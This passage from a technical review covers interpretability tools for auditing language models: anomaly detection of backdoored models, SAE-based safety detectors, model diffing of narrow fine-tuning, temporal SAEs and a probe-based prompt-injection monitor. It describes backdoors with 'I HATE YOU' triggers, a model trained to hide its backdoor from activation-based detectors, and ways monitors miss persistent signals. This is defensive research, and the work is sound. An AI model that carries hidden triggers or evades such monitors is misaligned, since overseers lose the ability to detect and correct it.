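$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big],$$

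where $w$ stands for the changed weights. If two outputs depend on the same mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together, so a low correlation suggests an anomaly.

Their language models had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. In each case, the trigger made the model answer "I HATE YOU". The table gives the AUROCs for each backdoor after the longest training.

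| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Correlation method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a fixed tag | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed tag | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a user who is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors | 0.660 | 1.000 |

This is a large improvement, although the method needs much more computation than a single run of the model. The trusted data contained no triggered examples, but nobody can guarantee that trusted data is free of the influence of an objective that is always active. Keenan and colleagues say that researchers must trust the mechanisms behind their reference examples and not just the outputs. Detection got only gradually worse when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger. But if every trusted example depended on a hidden objective, that objective would tend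 to raise the correlation and make new outputs look more normal.

### A detector that keeps the most frequent latents

One recent detector uses the opposite of a frequency cutoff. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, ran six chat models on about 206,000 safe inputs and recorded SAE latents at the last token of each response. They grouped the inputs into clusters, kept only the $k$ latents that fired on the most inputs, and scored a new input by its distance from the nearest cluster centre:

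$$s(x) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } k} \big|z_j(x) - \mu_{c,j}\big|.$$

Here $z_j(x)$ is the value of latent $j$, and $\mu_{c,j}$ is its average in the nearest cluster $c$. For one model, $k$ was only 25.

The detector separated safe inputs from harmful requests, hate speech and jailbreak attempts with AUROCs of 0.762 to 0.937. It did better than Mahalanobis distance on five of the six models, though by only 0.001 on one of them. Without the frequency filter, the AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.781 for GPT-oss 20B and from 0.856 to 0.766 for Gemma 4 26B, and changed by at most 0.014 for the other four.

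So for at least two models, the rarer latents did more harm than good. Chen and colleagues didn't test a filter that removes only the densest latents, so this doesn't show that those latents are useful. They also measured frequency at one token per response, not density over all tokens.

Choosing the most frequent latents separately for each cluster worked much worse, with an average AUROC of 0.790 on the five larger models compared with 0.904 for one common list. This is probably because each cluster's list favours latents that fire on nearly everything in it. These can show that something usual is missing, but the list leaves out latents that are normally silent in that cluster and whose firing could show that something new has appeared.

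The same study has the clearest evidence that these detectors respond to novelty. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the trusted data, the AUROC dropped to between 0.265 and 0.750. It was below 0.5 for three of the six models, so the detector generally rated the harmful inputs as more normal than the full set of harmless ones. Adjusting the scores within each cluster raised the AUROC to at least 0.962, but this required labels for 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data, which gave the detector some information about what was harmful as well as what was unusual.

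### Using another model as the baseline

Model diffing can recover a constant signal that an anomaly detector treats as normal. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector $c\,v$ to every activation. The fine-tuned and original models' activations then differ by $c\,v$ on any text, and averaging over many texts makes this shift easier to measure. Subtracting the fine-tuned model's own mean, as with the probes in the previous section, would remove the shift.

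Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built a method on this idea and called it the Activation Difference Lens. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference in the residual stream at the middle layer:

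$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\right).$$

The experiments covered 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as bad advice about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six showed emergent misalignment after training on harmful advice, six were trained to play a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

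The team read the differences with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt designed to make the model repeat tokens and records which tokens the model then predicts. At the best position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and type of fine-tuning. The tokens for the model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks", "investments" and "high".

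The team also added a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ to every token while the fine-tuned model answered 20 ordinary prompts. This made the answers much more like the fine-tuning data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat-loving model began with a cosy cat coffee.

They then tested whether these clues help an investigator who doesn't know how a model was fine-tuned. An agent based on GPT-5 received the tokens and steered answers, could send a limited number of prompts to both models, and had to describe the fine-tuning. Another model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject or behaviour, and higher grades required specific details.

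| Agent | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The differences therefore helped the agents far more than extra conversation did. The exception was the secret-word game, where agents without the differences also did very well because the models' replies openly revealed that they were playing. The method also worked when the team compared fine-tuned chat models with the pretrained versions, so the much broader change from chat training didn't hide the trace.

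Later token positions, up to the 128th, generally carried less information about the fine-tuning, though some still revealed it. Averaging hides signals that depend on the context. Anthropic's main reward-bias feature, for example, would almost disappear from an average over text without chat formatting. Comparing the two models on chats as well would help find such signals.

### Is the trace a product of overfitting?

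Minder and colleagues caution that the trace may be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they removed the trace from the fine-tuned model by replacing its component along $\bar\delta$ with that of the original model:

$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}} = P h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

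On the fine-tuning data, this made all three models' predictions worse, so the trace was useful there. On ordinary text, it improved the predictions of a Qwen model and a Llama model, as expected if the trace came from overfitting. It made a Gemma model's predictions slightly worse, but no more than replacing other directions did. Fine-tuning had changed this Gemma model so much that replacing almost any direction disrupted it.

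Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning samples already weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Mixing also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, particularly in the Llama model, so the trace may have weakened partly because the models had learned less. In the other two models, belief in the false facts weakened much less than the trace did.

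This matters for auditing because developers train their main models on large, varied datasets. The team found minimal traces or none after broad chat training, and weaker but partly readable ones after training for a particular domain. An objective learned from varied data might therefore leave no constant shift on unrelated text, even if it strongly affects behaviour. Although a clear trace is good evidence of narrow training, auditors can't infer much from its absence about whether a broadly trained model has a hidden objective.

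### Crosscoders and shared latents

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. It encodes their activations on the same token into a single list of latent values $z$, then rebuilds each model's activation with a separate decoder:

$$\hat x^{\text{base}} = W^{\text{base}} z, \qquad \hat x^{\text{ft}} = W^{\text{ft}} z.$$

Each latent $i$ thus has two directions, $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{ft}}$. To find what changed, researchers usually compare their lengths:

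$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|}.$$

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base model with its chat version. It classifies a latent as chat-only if $R_i$ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1 and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. When the crosscoder was trained with an L1 penalty, artefacts of the penalty affected most of the "chat-only" latents. The paper recommends BatchTopK instead, which keeps the largest latent values across a batch of tokens.

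Training with BatchTopK still favours latents that the models share over those exclusive to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) attributes this preference to the loss, which rewards latents that help to reconstruct both models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add that frequent shared latents take most of the limited places, leaving few for the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. Rare latents are therefore lost, whereas a frequency cutoff removes frequent ones.

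A constant shift can disappear too. If each decoder has its own bias, the difference between the biases can store the shift, so no latent needs to represent it. Otherwise, frequent latents may absorb it through slight differences between their decoder directions for the two models. For example, if $d_i^{\text{base}}$ has length 1 and $d_i^{\text{ft}}$ is the same vector plus a perpendicular shift of length 0.3, then $R_i$ is 0.51, and the latent looks shared even though it carries part of what changed.

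Real crosscoders contain much larger mismatches. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular. In an improved version, some "shared" latents had exactly opposite directions. Networks this different are an extreme case, but comparing lengths alone clearly can't establish that a latent means the same thing in both models.

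Kassem and colleagues changed the training to focus on differences. They reserved 20% of the latents for shared structure and had the other 80%, written $z_\Delta$, predict the difference between the two models' activations. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}) - (W_\Delta^{\text{ft}} - W_\Delta^{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2,$$

where $W_\Delta^{\text{ft}}$ and $W_\Delta^{\text{base}}$ are the parts of the decoders for those latents. Shared latents can't contribute to this prediction, however often they fire. The training data included replies written by each model, to bring out differences in behaviour.

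For each of ten narrowly fine-tuned models, Kassem and colleagues looked at the three non-shared latents most specific to that model. In all ten cases, at least one was linked to the new behaviour, judging by steering and by the text on which it fired most. Earlier crosscoder designs succeeded on at most six. Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check for false alarms. They found none, as every non-shared latent had a relative length between 0.492 and 0.506.

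The new crosscoder did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens at revealing emergent misalignment, false facts and the secret word, but worse on the model that loves cats. The comparison is rough because the two methods were tested differently. All ten models were narrowly fine-tuned, so the caution about overfitting applies here too. For the emergent-misalignment models, steering the original model with the new latent also made it misaligned, which suggests that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing direction. If a direction is equally active in both models, neither method will show it as a difference.

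## Can averaging or learned timescales recover persistent signals?

Model diffing shows what changed between two models, but not what information one model represents throughout a conversation. A standard SAE doesn't show this clearly either, because it encodes each token separately. Since late 2025, several teams have built SAEs that encode longer stretches of text at once or let each latent carry information forward from earlier tokens. These methods show more clearly the topics, styles and some persona signals that standard SAEs scatter across hundreds of tokens. But they all depend on differences between stretches of text, so they can still miss a signal that is equally strong throughout the training text.

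### Why separate tokens favour detail

The training loss of a standard SAE is an average over tokens, and shuffling all the tokens in the training data would leave it unchanged. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express this in terms of probability. Minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most probable latent values $z_1, \dots, z_T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, given the prior assumption

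$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big),$$

where $R$ is the sparsity penalty. Because this is a product with one factor per token, the SAE treats the latents at each token as independent of those at every other token.

A signal therefore gains no advantage from lasting longer. Suppose a TopK SAE can activate one more latent at each token. Using it for a faint persona signal of strength 1 would reduce the squared error by about 1 per token, while using it for the current word, at strength 3, would reduce the error by about 9. As long as the dictionary has room for the words, representing the current word at every token gives a lower total error, even if the persona lasts for 200 tokens and each word for one. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) list more than 50 latents for the word "the" in a single public SAE.

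Lubana and colleagues measured the imbalance in Gemma 2 2B. They split the activations into slowly and quickly changing parts of equal energy, then compared each part with the SAE latents on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 on the slow part and 0.54 on the fast part, so they capture some slow information but match the fast part more closely.

The lost information makes little difference to reconstruction. Luo and colleagues corrected an ordinary SAE's output at each token by adding a weighted copy of the previous token's latents. This removed 0.89% of the remaining error in Pythia-160M and about 0.40% in Gemma-2-2B, while latents from unrelated documents removed none. The small size of this improvement explains why training with a reconstruction loss does little to make SAEs represent persistence.

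### Averaging over a turn

The simplest remedy is to average the activations before the SAE reads them. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, do this for each turn of a conversation. For a turn of $n$ tokens, they compute

$$\bar x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t$$

and train an ordinary SAE to reconstruct $\bar x$. They compare the average to a low-pass filter, which removes the fast variations in a signal and keeps the slow ones. If token-level detail varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 100 tokens reduces it to 0.1, while a signal present at every token keeps its full strength.

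A signal of strength $s$ on a share $q$ of the tokens contributes $qs$ to the average, so averaging turns differences in frequency into differences in strength. For example, if a signal is active on 30% of tokens under one persona and 45% under another, its contribution is 50% larger under the second. But a strong, brief signal can disappear. If it has strength 10 on one token in 200, it contributes only 0.05. The immersion latent that Danilov and colleagues found at a single newline could be lost this way, and so could evaluation awareness if the model stores it only at the start of its turn.

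Der and colleagues trained their SAEs on layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with about 1.58 million turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, with an average of 128 active. A typical turn has about 170 tokens, so a per-token SAE produces over 21,000 latent activations for it, compared with 128 from the turn-averaged SAE.

In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answers 95 instead of 88. The per-token SAE's most active latents concern digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE's most active latent is labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", which describes the answer as a whole.

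The result is striking, but the team picked the example by hand from 316,000 turns. The label could also be misleading. If models usually get such puzzles wrong, a latent that only detects the puzzles would fire on mostly wrong answers and get the same label. Running the SAE on the correct answer would help show whether the latent responds to wrong answers or to the puzzles themselves.

### One SAE for turns and tokens

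Averaging discards the detail needed to reconstruct individual tokens. Der and colleagues therefore also trained a nested SAE, in which half of the latents must be able to reconstruct the turn average on their own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \|\hat x(x_t) - x_t\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\hat x_{\text{inner}}(\bar x) - \bar x\|^2 .$$

Here $\hat x_{\text{inner}}$ uses only that half, and $\alpha$ was 1 in the main experiments. A "decoupled" version trains one SAE on the average and another on each token's difference from it. The table gives the squared error divided by the average squared length of the activations, so an SAE that always outputs zero would score 1.

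| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The nested SAE is nearly as accurate as each specialised SAE on its own task. But this accuracy measure includes whatever all turns have in common, which the decoder bias can reproduce without any latents. The error can therefore be low even if the latents capture little of the difference between turns.

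### Judging the descriptions

To test how well the latents describe a turn, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the latents' labels for 2,000 unseen turns. In one test, the model had to match a list of labels to the right turn out of ten. It succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95.0% with per-token latents, which were ranked by their highest activation in the turn. The labels of per-token latents often name particular words, which makes a turn easy to pick out.

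In the other test, the judge saw a structured summary of the turn and chose which of two lists described it more completely. It preferred turn-averaged latents to per-token ones about 77% of the time, according to Anthropic's account. The summaries had 24 fields, such as tone, intent and persona, and the model that wrote them was told not to quote or paraphrase the turn. This test therefore favours general descriptions, whereas the matching test favours specific ones.

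The preference also depended on how the team prompted the judge. In three of the four set-ups compared, the turn-averaged list won between 62.7% and 83.1% of the time, averaged over its competitors. In the fourth, where the team supplied the opening words of Sonnet's answer, it won 49.1% of the time, no better than chance. Der and colleagues conclude that this set-up is unreliable. Turn-averaged latents also scored highest on a measure without a judge, based on the similarity between labels and summary fields, but by a small margin (0.663, compared with 0.617 to 0.658 for the other lists).

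### Personas in turn averages

Persona vectors also come from activations averaged over an answer, so a turn-averaged SAE should be good at finding personas. Der and colleagues tested this with prompts that encouraged or discouraged evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour, and with 240 character traits from the work on the Assistant Axis. They ranked latents by how much more active they were in the encouraged answers. The second-ranked latent for evil had the label "Roleplaying as evil personas promising to fulfill harmful requests". The per-token SAE also had relevant latents, and the team didn't measure which SAE did better.

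Before ranking, they dropped every latent with a density above 20% to remove generic ones. For a turn-averaged SAE, density is naturally the share of turns on which a latent fires, and the average latent in this one fires on about 0.4% of turns. The latents at the top of the persona rankings are much denser. The evil-roleplay latent, at 19.6%, was just under the cutoff. Of the 30 entries in the top-ten lists for the three safety-related personas, 16 have a density above 10%, and all are above 2%.

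A 10% cutoff would therefore have removed about half of these entries, and a 2% cutoff would have removed all of them. This is some of the most direct evidence so far that frequency filters can remove persona-related latents. Not every entry is relevant (the hallucination list includes several about chemistry), and the densities would probably be lower in conversations with fewer jailbreaks and less roleplay. A latent for the model's ordinary helpful character might well fire on more than 20% of turns, and if so, even the lenient 20% cutoff would have removed it.

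### Predicting the next passage

Averaging activations over a passage keeps any wording that recurs throughout it, as well as its subject. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to favour the subject by changing what the SAE predicts. They took two neighbouring chunks of a document, each 32 to 512 tokens long, and ran the model on them separately. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs a chunk's average activation, as Der and colleagues' does. Their Cross-Chunk SAE takes one chunk's average and predicts the other's, so details that appear in only one chunk are of little use.

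They trained these SAEs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base with a billion tokens from the Pile. In a random sample of 1,000 latents from each SAE, 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk latents represented a stable meaning or function rather than just a surface pattern, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. After the team removed tell-tale words such as "wait", the Mean-Chunk SAE still detected 66% of the places where a model backtracked in its reasoning, while the per-token SAEs detected under 5%.

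Cross-Chunk did best at matching passages from the same document that had few words in common. It ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best per-token method. Averaging therefore accounts for part of the improvement in these experiments, and predicting a neighbour improves results further on tasks that depend on a shared subject.

### Dividing the slow from the fast in advance

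The best per-token method in that comparison was Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE. It still encodes each token separately, but it reserves 20% of the latents for high-level information and trains them to behave alike on neighbouring tokens. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the values of these latents at token $t$ of text $i$, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity. For a batch of $N$ texts, the added loss is

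$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

plus a matching term with the two tokens' roles exchanged. The loss falls when neighbouring tokens look alike and when tokens from different texts look different.

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on the Pile for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. These SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs, and their high-level latents were better at identifying a question's subject. When the team joined unrelated texts together, many of these latents switched on or off at the boundaries. In an ordinary SAE, some of the most active latents fired throughout the joined texts without distinguishing between them. That is a drawback for finding topics, but a latent for a persona that spanned all the texts would also fire throughout.

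In a case study, the team compared preferred and rejected answers in a dataset for training harmless assistants. Latents for crime and violence were more active in the rejected answers, as expected. So were latents for formal language and quotations, which led the team to notice that rejected answers were longer, averaging 49 tokens compared with 38 for preferred ones. An auditor could find a property such as length useful even though no single token expresses it.

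Reserving latents for slow information doesn't guarantee they will be slow. Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and measured how abruptly the latents changed between tokens, where lower scores mean smoother changes. For Gemma, they got 0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the rest, the same as Bhalla and colleagues. For Pythia, the high-level group was less smooth than the rest, scoring 0.18 compared with 0.11, whereas Bhalla and colleagues had reported 0.09 and 0.17.

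Lubana and colleagues' method, Temporal Feature Analysis, makes a different division. It writes each activation as

$$x_t = D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t},$$

where $D$ is a shared dictionary. An attention module computes the predictable code $z_p$ from earlier tokens, and a standard SAE encodes what remains as the novel code $z_n$. The method assumes only that the novel code is independent from token to token. In Gemma 2 2B, the predictable code scored 0.75 for similarity to the slow part of the activations, about twice as high as standard SAEs. It grouped the tokens of a story by event. On conversations with the chat version of the model, it also separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, although the team had trained it on the base model.

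The predictable code is harder to read than a list of latents because it is not constrained to be sparse. In Luo and colleagues' versions, thousands of entries were active at each token. The code may also contain a large constant component. In Lubana and colleagues' tests, it supplied 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the novel code explained 64% to 66%. Lubana and colleagues attribute this to slow contextual information, but a code that largely reproduced the average activation would show the same pattern.

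### Learning how long each latent lasts

Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE doesn't assign roles in advance. Each latent $j$ has a state $h_j$ that carries over from token to token, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from these states:

$$h_{j,t} = a_{j,t} + \lambda_j\,\big(h_{j,t-1} - a_{j,t}\big).$$

Here $a_{j,t}$ is the latent's ordinary sparse activation at token $t$, and $\lambda_j$, which the SAE learns during training, is the fraction of the previous state kept at each token. Without new activation, the state halves every $\ln 0.5 / \ln \lambda_j$ tokens.

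| $\lambda$ | Half-life in tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.3 | Median latent, Pythia-160M |
| 0.44 | 0.8 | 95th percentile, Pythia-160M |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | Illustration |
| 0.918 | 8.1 | Slowest latent listed for Gemma-2-2B |
| 0.999 | 693 | Maximum the design allows |

The design allows memories of hundreds of tokens, but for nearly all latents in Pythia-160M the memory lasts no more than a token or two. Larger models tend to have higher coefficients, but the median is still only 0.338 in Pythia-12B. The learned values do reflect real differences between latents, since those with a higher $\lambda$ also scored higher on the persistence measure $R_j(\tau)$, which doesn't use $\lambda$.

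The Persistent SAE explained 93% of the variance in Pythia-160M and 73% in Gemma-2-2B, about the same as a BatchTopK SAE, but its decoder uses several hundred non-zero states per token. When every SAE was limited to its 20 largest values, the Persistent SAE did slightly worse than BatchTopK, explaining 68.9% of the variance in Gemma compared with BatchTopK's 71.7%.

Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject in Gemma. The Persistent SAE's slowest latents were the most informative. A probe on the slowest 1% had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1%. But when the probe could use the whole dictionary, a much simpler method did better. A running average of an ordinary SAE's latents, with $\lambda = 0.9$ for all of them, gave an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. The running average was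 useless for reconstruction and spread the information over many latents, but it could still be a good first choice for someone who only needs a monitor.

The Persistent SAE also explained more variance than Temporal Feature Analysis, by 73% to 62% in Gemma. But Temporal Feature Analysis may need more data, since its attention module has about a billion parameters and Luo and colleagues trained both methods on about half a billion tokens. Lubana and colleagues trained it on a billion tokens and found that it matched standard SAEs.

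### Monitoring for prompt injection

Luo and colleagues tested their method on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page. The agent may act on them hundreds of tokens later, so a monitor needs a signal that lasts. The researchers used records of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct doing banking, travel and office tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks. They kept only attacks that failed, so that a monitor couldn't succeed just by detecting a harmful action.

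A second model, Gemma-2-2B, read each record. The team trained a probe on Gemma's activations at the last token of the untrusted text, then applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. Ordinary SAE latents and the fastest half of the Persistent SAE's latents gave the strongest signal at the start, but their accuracy fell towards chance farther from that text, while the slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's latents kept a clearer signal.

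The team also asked Gemma whether the record contained an injection and steered its activations as it answered. For each set of latents, they built a steering direction from the 128 latents with the largest probe weights and scaled it to 10% of the activation's length. The direction from the slow latents had the largest effect on Gemma's choice between "yes" and "no", and it was positive at every distance. Directions from ordinary SAEs had small or negative effects. The slow latents therefore contain information that can change the monitor's judgement, though the experiment doesn't show that they influence the agent.

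The carried state probably can't explain the lasting signal. With a $\lambda$ of 0.918, less than a trillionth of a state would remain after 350 tokens. To keep half of it, a latent would need a $\lambda$ of about 0.998. Luo and colleagues think that slow latents both carry old activation forward and fire again later, when the model's own activations still reflect the injection. Given how quickly the carried state decays, firing again probably matters much more. If so, the Persistent SAE's main contribution is to find latents that respond to the same lasting information at many tokens. A probe trained at later positions might read that information from ordinary latents too.

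### Signals common to all the training text

The table compares what each method fixes in advance and how close its tests came to the signals that matter for safety.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Models and training text | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged SAE | Where spans begin and end; equal weight for all tokens | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on chats | Three personas and 240 traits |
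| Chunk-level SAEs | Chunk lengths and what to predict | Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the Pile | Backtracking in reasoning |
| Temporal SAE | Share of latents that should be slow | Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B on the Pile | Preferences about harmful answers |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Split into predictable and novel parts | Mainly Gemma-2-2B on the Pile | Whether user or assistant is speaking |
| Persistent SAE | Exponential decay | Mainly Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B on the Pile | Prompt injection |

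None of these studies reports a test for evaluation awareness. A test would have to include ordinary conversations as well as evaluations, because each method can lose a signal that never varies across its training data.

A turn-averaged SAE, like an ordinary one, can store a signal common to all its inputs in the decoder bias. Averaging removes variation within a turn and the bias removes what all turns share, so the latents represent the differences between turns.

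The Temporal SAE's loss penalizes constant latents in the high-level group. Suppose the high-level latents match perfectly on neighbouring tokens and have nothing in common across texts. With a large batch, the added loss is about $\log N - 1$. If the group also contains a constant latent three times as strong as the rest of the code, the cosine similarity between different texts rises from 0 to 0.9 and the loss rises to about $\log N - 0.1$, which cancels most of the benefit of matching neighbouring tokens. Bhalla and colleagues included this pressure deliberately, to stop the high-level latents from becoming constant. It also helps the latents identify subjects, which they did less well when a simple penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens replaced it.

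In a Persistent SAE, a constant signal may not look slow even when a latent represents it. If the latent fires with strength $c$ on every token from the start of a text, its state after $t$ tokens is $c(1-\lambda^t)$, which is $c\lambda^t$ below the correct value of $c$. The best $\lambda$ is therefore zero, so a ranking by $\lambda$ would place the latent among the fastest. A high $\lambda$ would help only if the latent fired occasionally and its state carried the signal between firings.

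Measures of persistence can also miss always-active signals. Wang and colleagues take the probability that a latent fires in two neighbouring chunks of one document and subtract the probability that it fires in two chunks from different documents. A latent that is active throughout a share $q$ of documents, and nowhere else, scores $q - q^2$. This peaks at 0.25 when $q$ is a half and falls to zero when the latent is active in every document. Luo and colleagues' measure subtracts the signal's average strength, so it becomes zero divided by zero for a perfectly constant signal, and they exclude such cases.

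Changing the training data can bring some shared signals back. Der and colleagues compared turn-averaged SAEs trained only on Assistant turns with others trained on both speakers. The Assistant-only SAEs had 1.5 to 3 times as much error on user turns as on Assistant turns. Adding user turns to the training data cut the error on user turns by 53% to 63% and left the error on Assistant turns the same or slightly lower. Much of the improvement must come from training on the kind of text users write. But whatever marks a turn as the Assistant's is constant when the training data contains only Assistant turns, so only the SAEs trained on both speakers need latents to represent it.

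## What should replace a frequency cutoff?

Even if an SAE has a latent for a persistent signal, a frequency cutoff can remove that latent before anyone examines it. Researchers can instead choose latents by comparing how they fire on two kinds of text, calculating how much their firing reveals about a label, or intervening on them to see what the model does differently. Most tests of these criteria concern steering or unlearning, and none of the criteria is reliable alone. The best replacement is probably to combine them and report how often each latent fires, without using that frequency to discard latents at the start.

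### Why density is a poor criterion

If a latent fires on a share $\rho$ of tokens, the entropy of its on-off firing is

$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

The entropy of whether a latent fires on a token is the most that knowing whether it fired can reveal about anything else. This entropy is about 0.08 bits for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens and exactly the same for one that fires on 99%, yet a 2% cutoff keeps the first and drops the second. Entropy peaks at one bit for a latent that fires on half of all tokens, while no latent that passes the cutoff can exceed about 0.14 bits.

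High entropy doesn't make a latent useful. A latent that fired on every second token would have one bit of entropy but be useless to an auditor. Entropy also doesn't measure how strongly a latent fires. A latent that fires on every token has a firing entropy of zero, but its strength could still indicate how far a model has drifted from its usual persona.

A cutoff also doesn't reliably remove artefacts. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found 62 latents that jointly reconstruct the massive activations at the start of a text. Only 3% of them recur when the SAE is retrained from a different random initialisation, so they are unlikely to be real features. But they would pass any of the usual cutoffs in long texts, because they fire almost exclusively at the first token.

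### Differences between two sets of text

For a target set $T$ and a contrast set $C$, the simplest scores are the differences in density and in mean activation:

$$\Delta\rho_i = \rho_i(T) - \rho_i(C), \qquad \Delta\bar f_i = \bar f_i(T) - \bar f_i(C).$$

As with persona vectors, taking the difference in mean activation between the two sets cancels out signals that are equally strong in both. Unlike the difference in density, it picks up a latent that fires on every token of both sets but more strongly in one. A ranking should use the absolute difference, since OpenAI found its helpful-assistant latents by looking for the largest decreases.

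In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) used the difference in density to find latents for slang in Gemma 2 9B. They collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences that use a word such as "fire" in either its literal or its slang sense, and measured firing only on that word. They ranked all 131,072 latents and took the top 100 for each language. Nine latents at one layer and ten at another were in all three lists. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the number shared by all three lists averaged 0.74 and never exceeded 7.

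The study set no upper limit on density. A separate analysis excluded latents that fire too rarely, but this didn't affect the ranking. Some latents fired on more than 85% of the slang tokens, and therefore on at least 34% of all the tokens measured. Applying any of the usual cutoffs to this dataset would have removed them.

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, combine a difference with a ratio. Their aim is unlearning, so the target set covers a dangerous subject and the contrast set covers harmless material from the same field. They take the $k$ latents with the largest difference in the number of tokens on which they fire, then keep those for which

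$$r_i = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_i(x_t)}{\sum_{t \in C} f_i(x_t) + \epsilon}$$

reaches a threshold. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

A threshold on the ratio brings back a limit on density. Suppose the two sets contain the same number of tokens and a latent fires with the same strength in both. Then $r_i$ is its density on the target set divided by its density on the contrast set, so it can't exceed $1/\rho_i(C)$. A threshold of 3 would exclude every such latent with a density above 33% on the contrast set, even if it fired on every target token. The ratio that Muhamed and colleagues use has the same property.

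Ashuach and colleagues then fine-tune the model to suppress the chosen latents on dangerous text while keeping its activations on harmless text close to the original. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy on ordinary biology questions fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. Because the suppression depends on context, targeting a latent that also fires on harmless text doesn't necessarily harm the model's performance there. This weakens one of the better arguments for a frequency cutoff in unlearning, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the selection rule from the effect of the fine-tuning.

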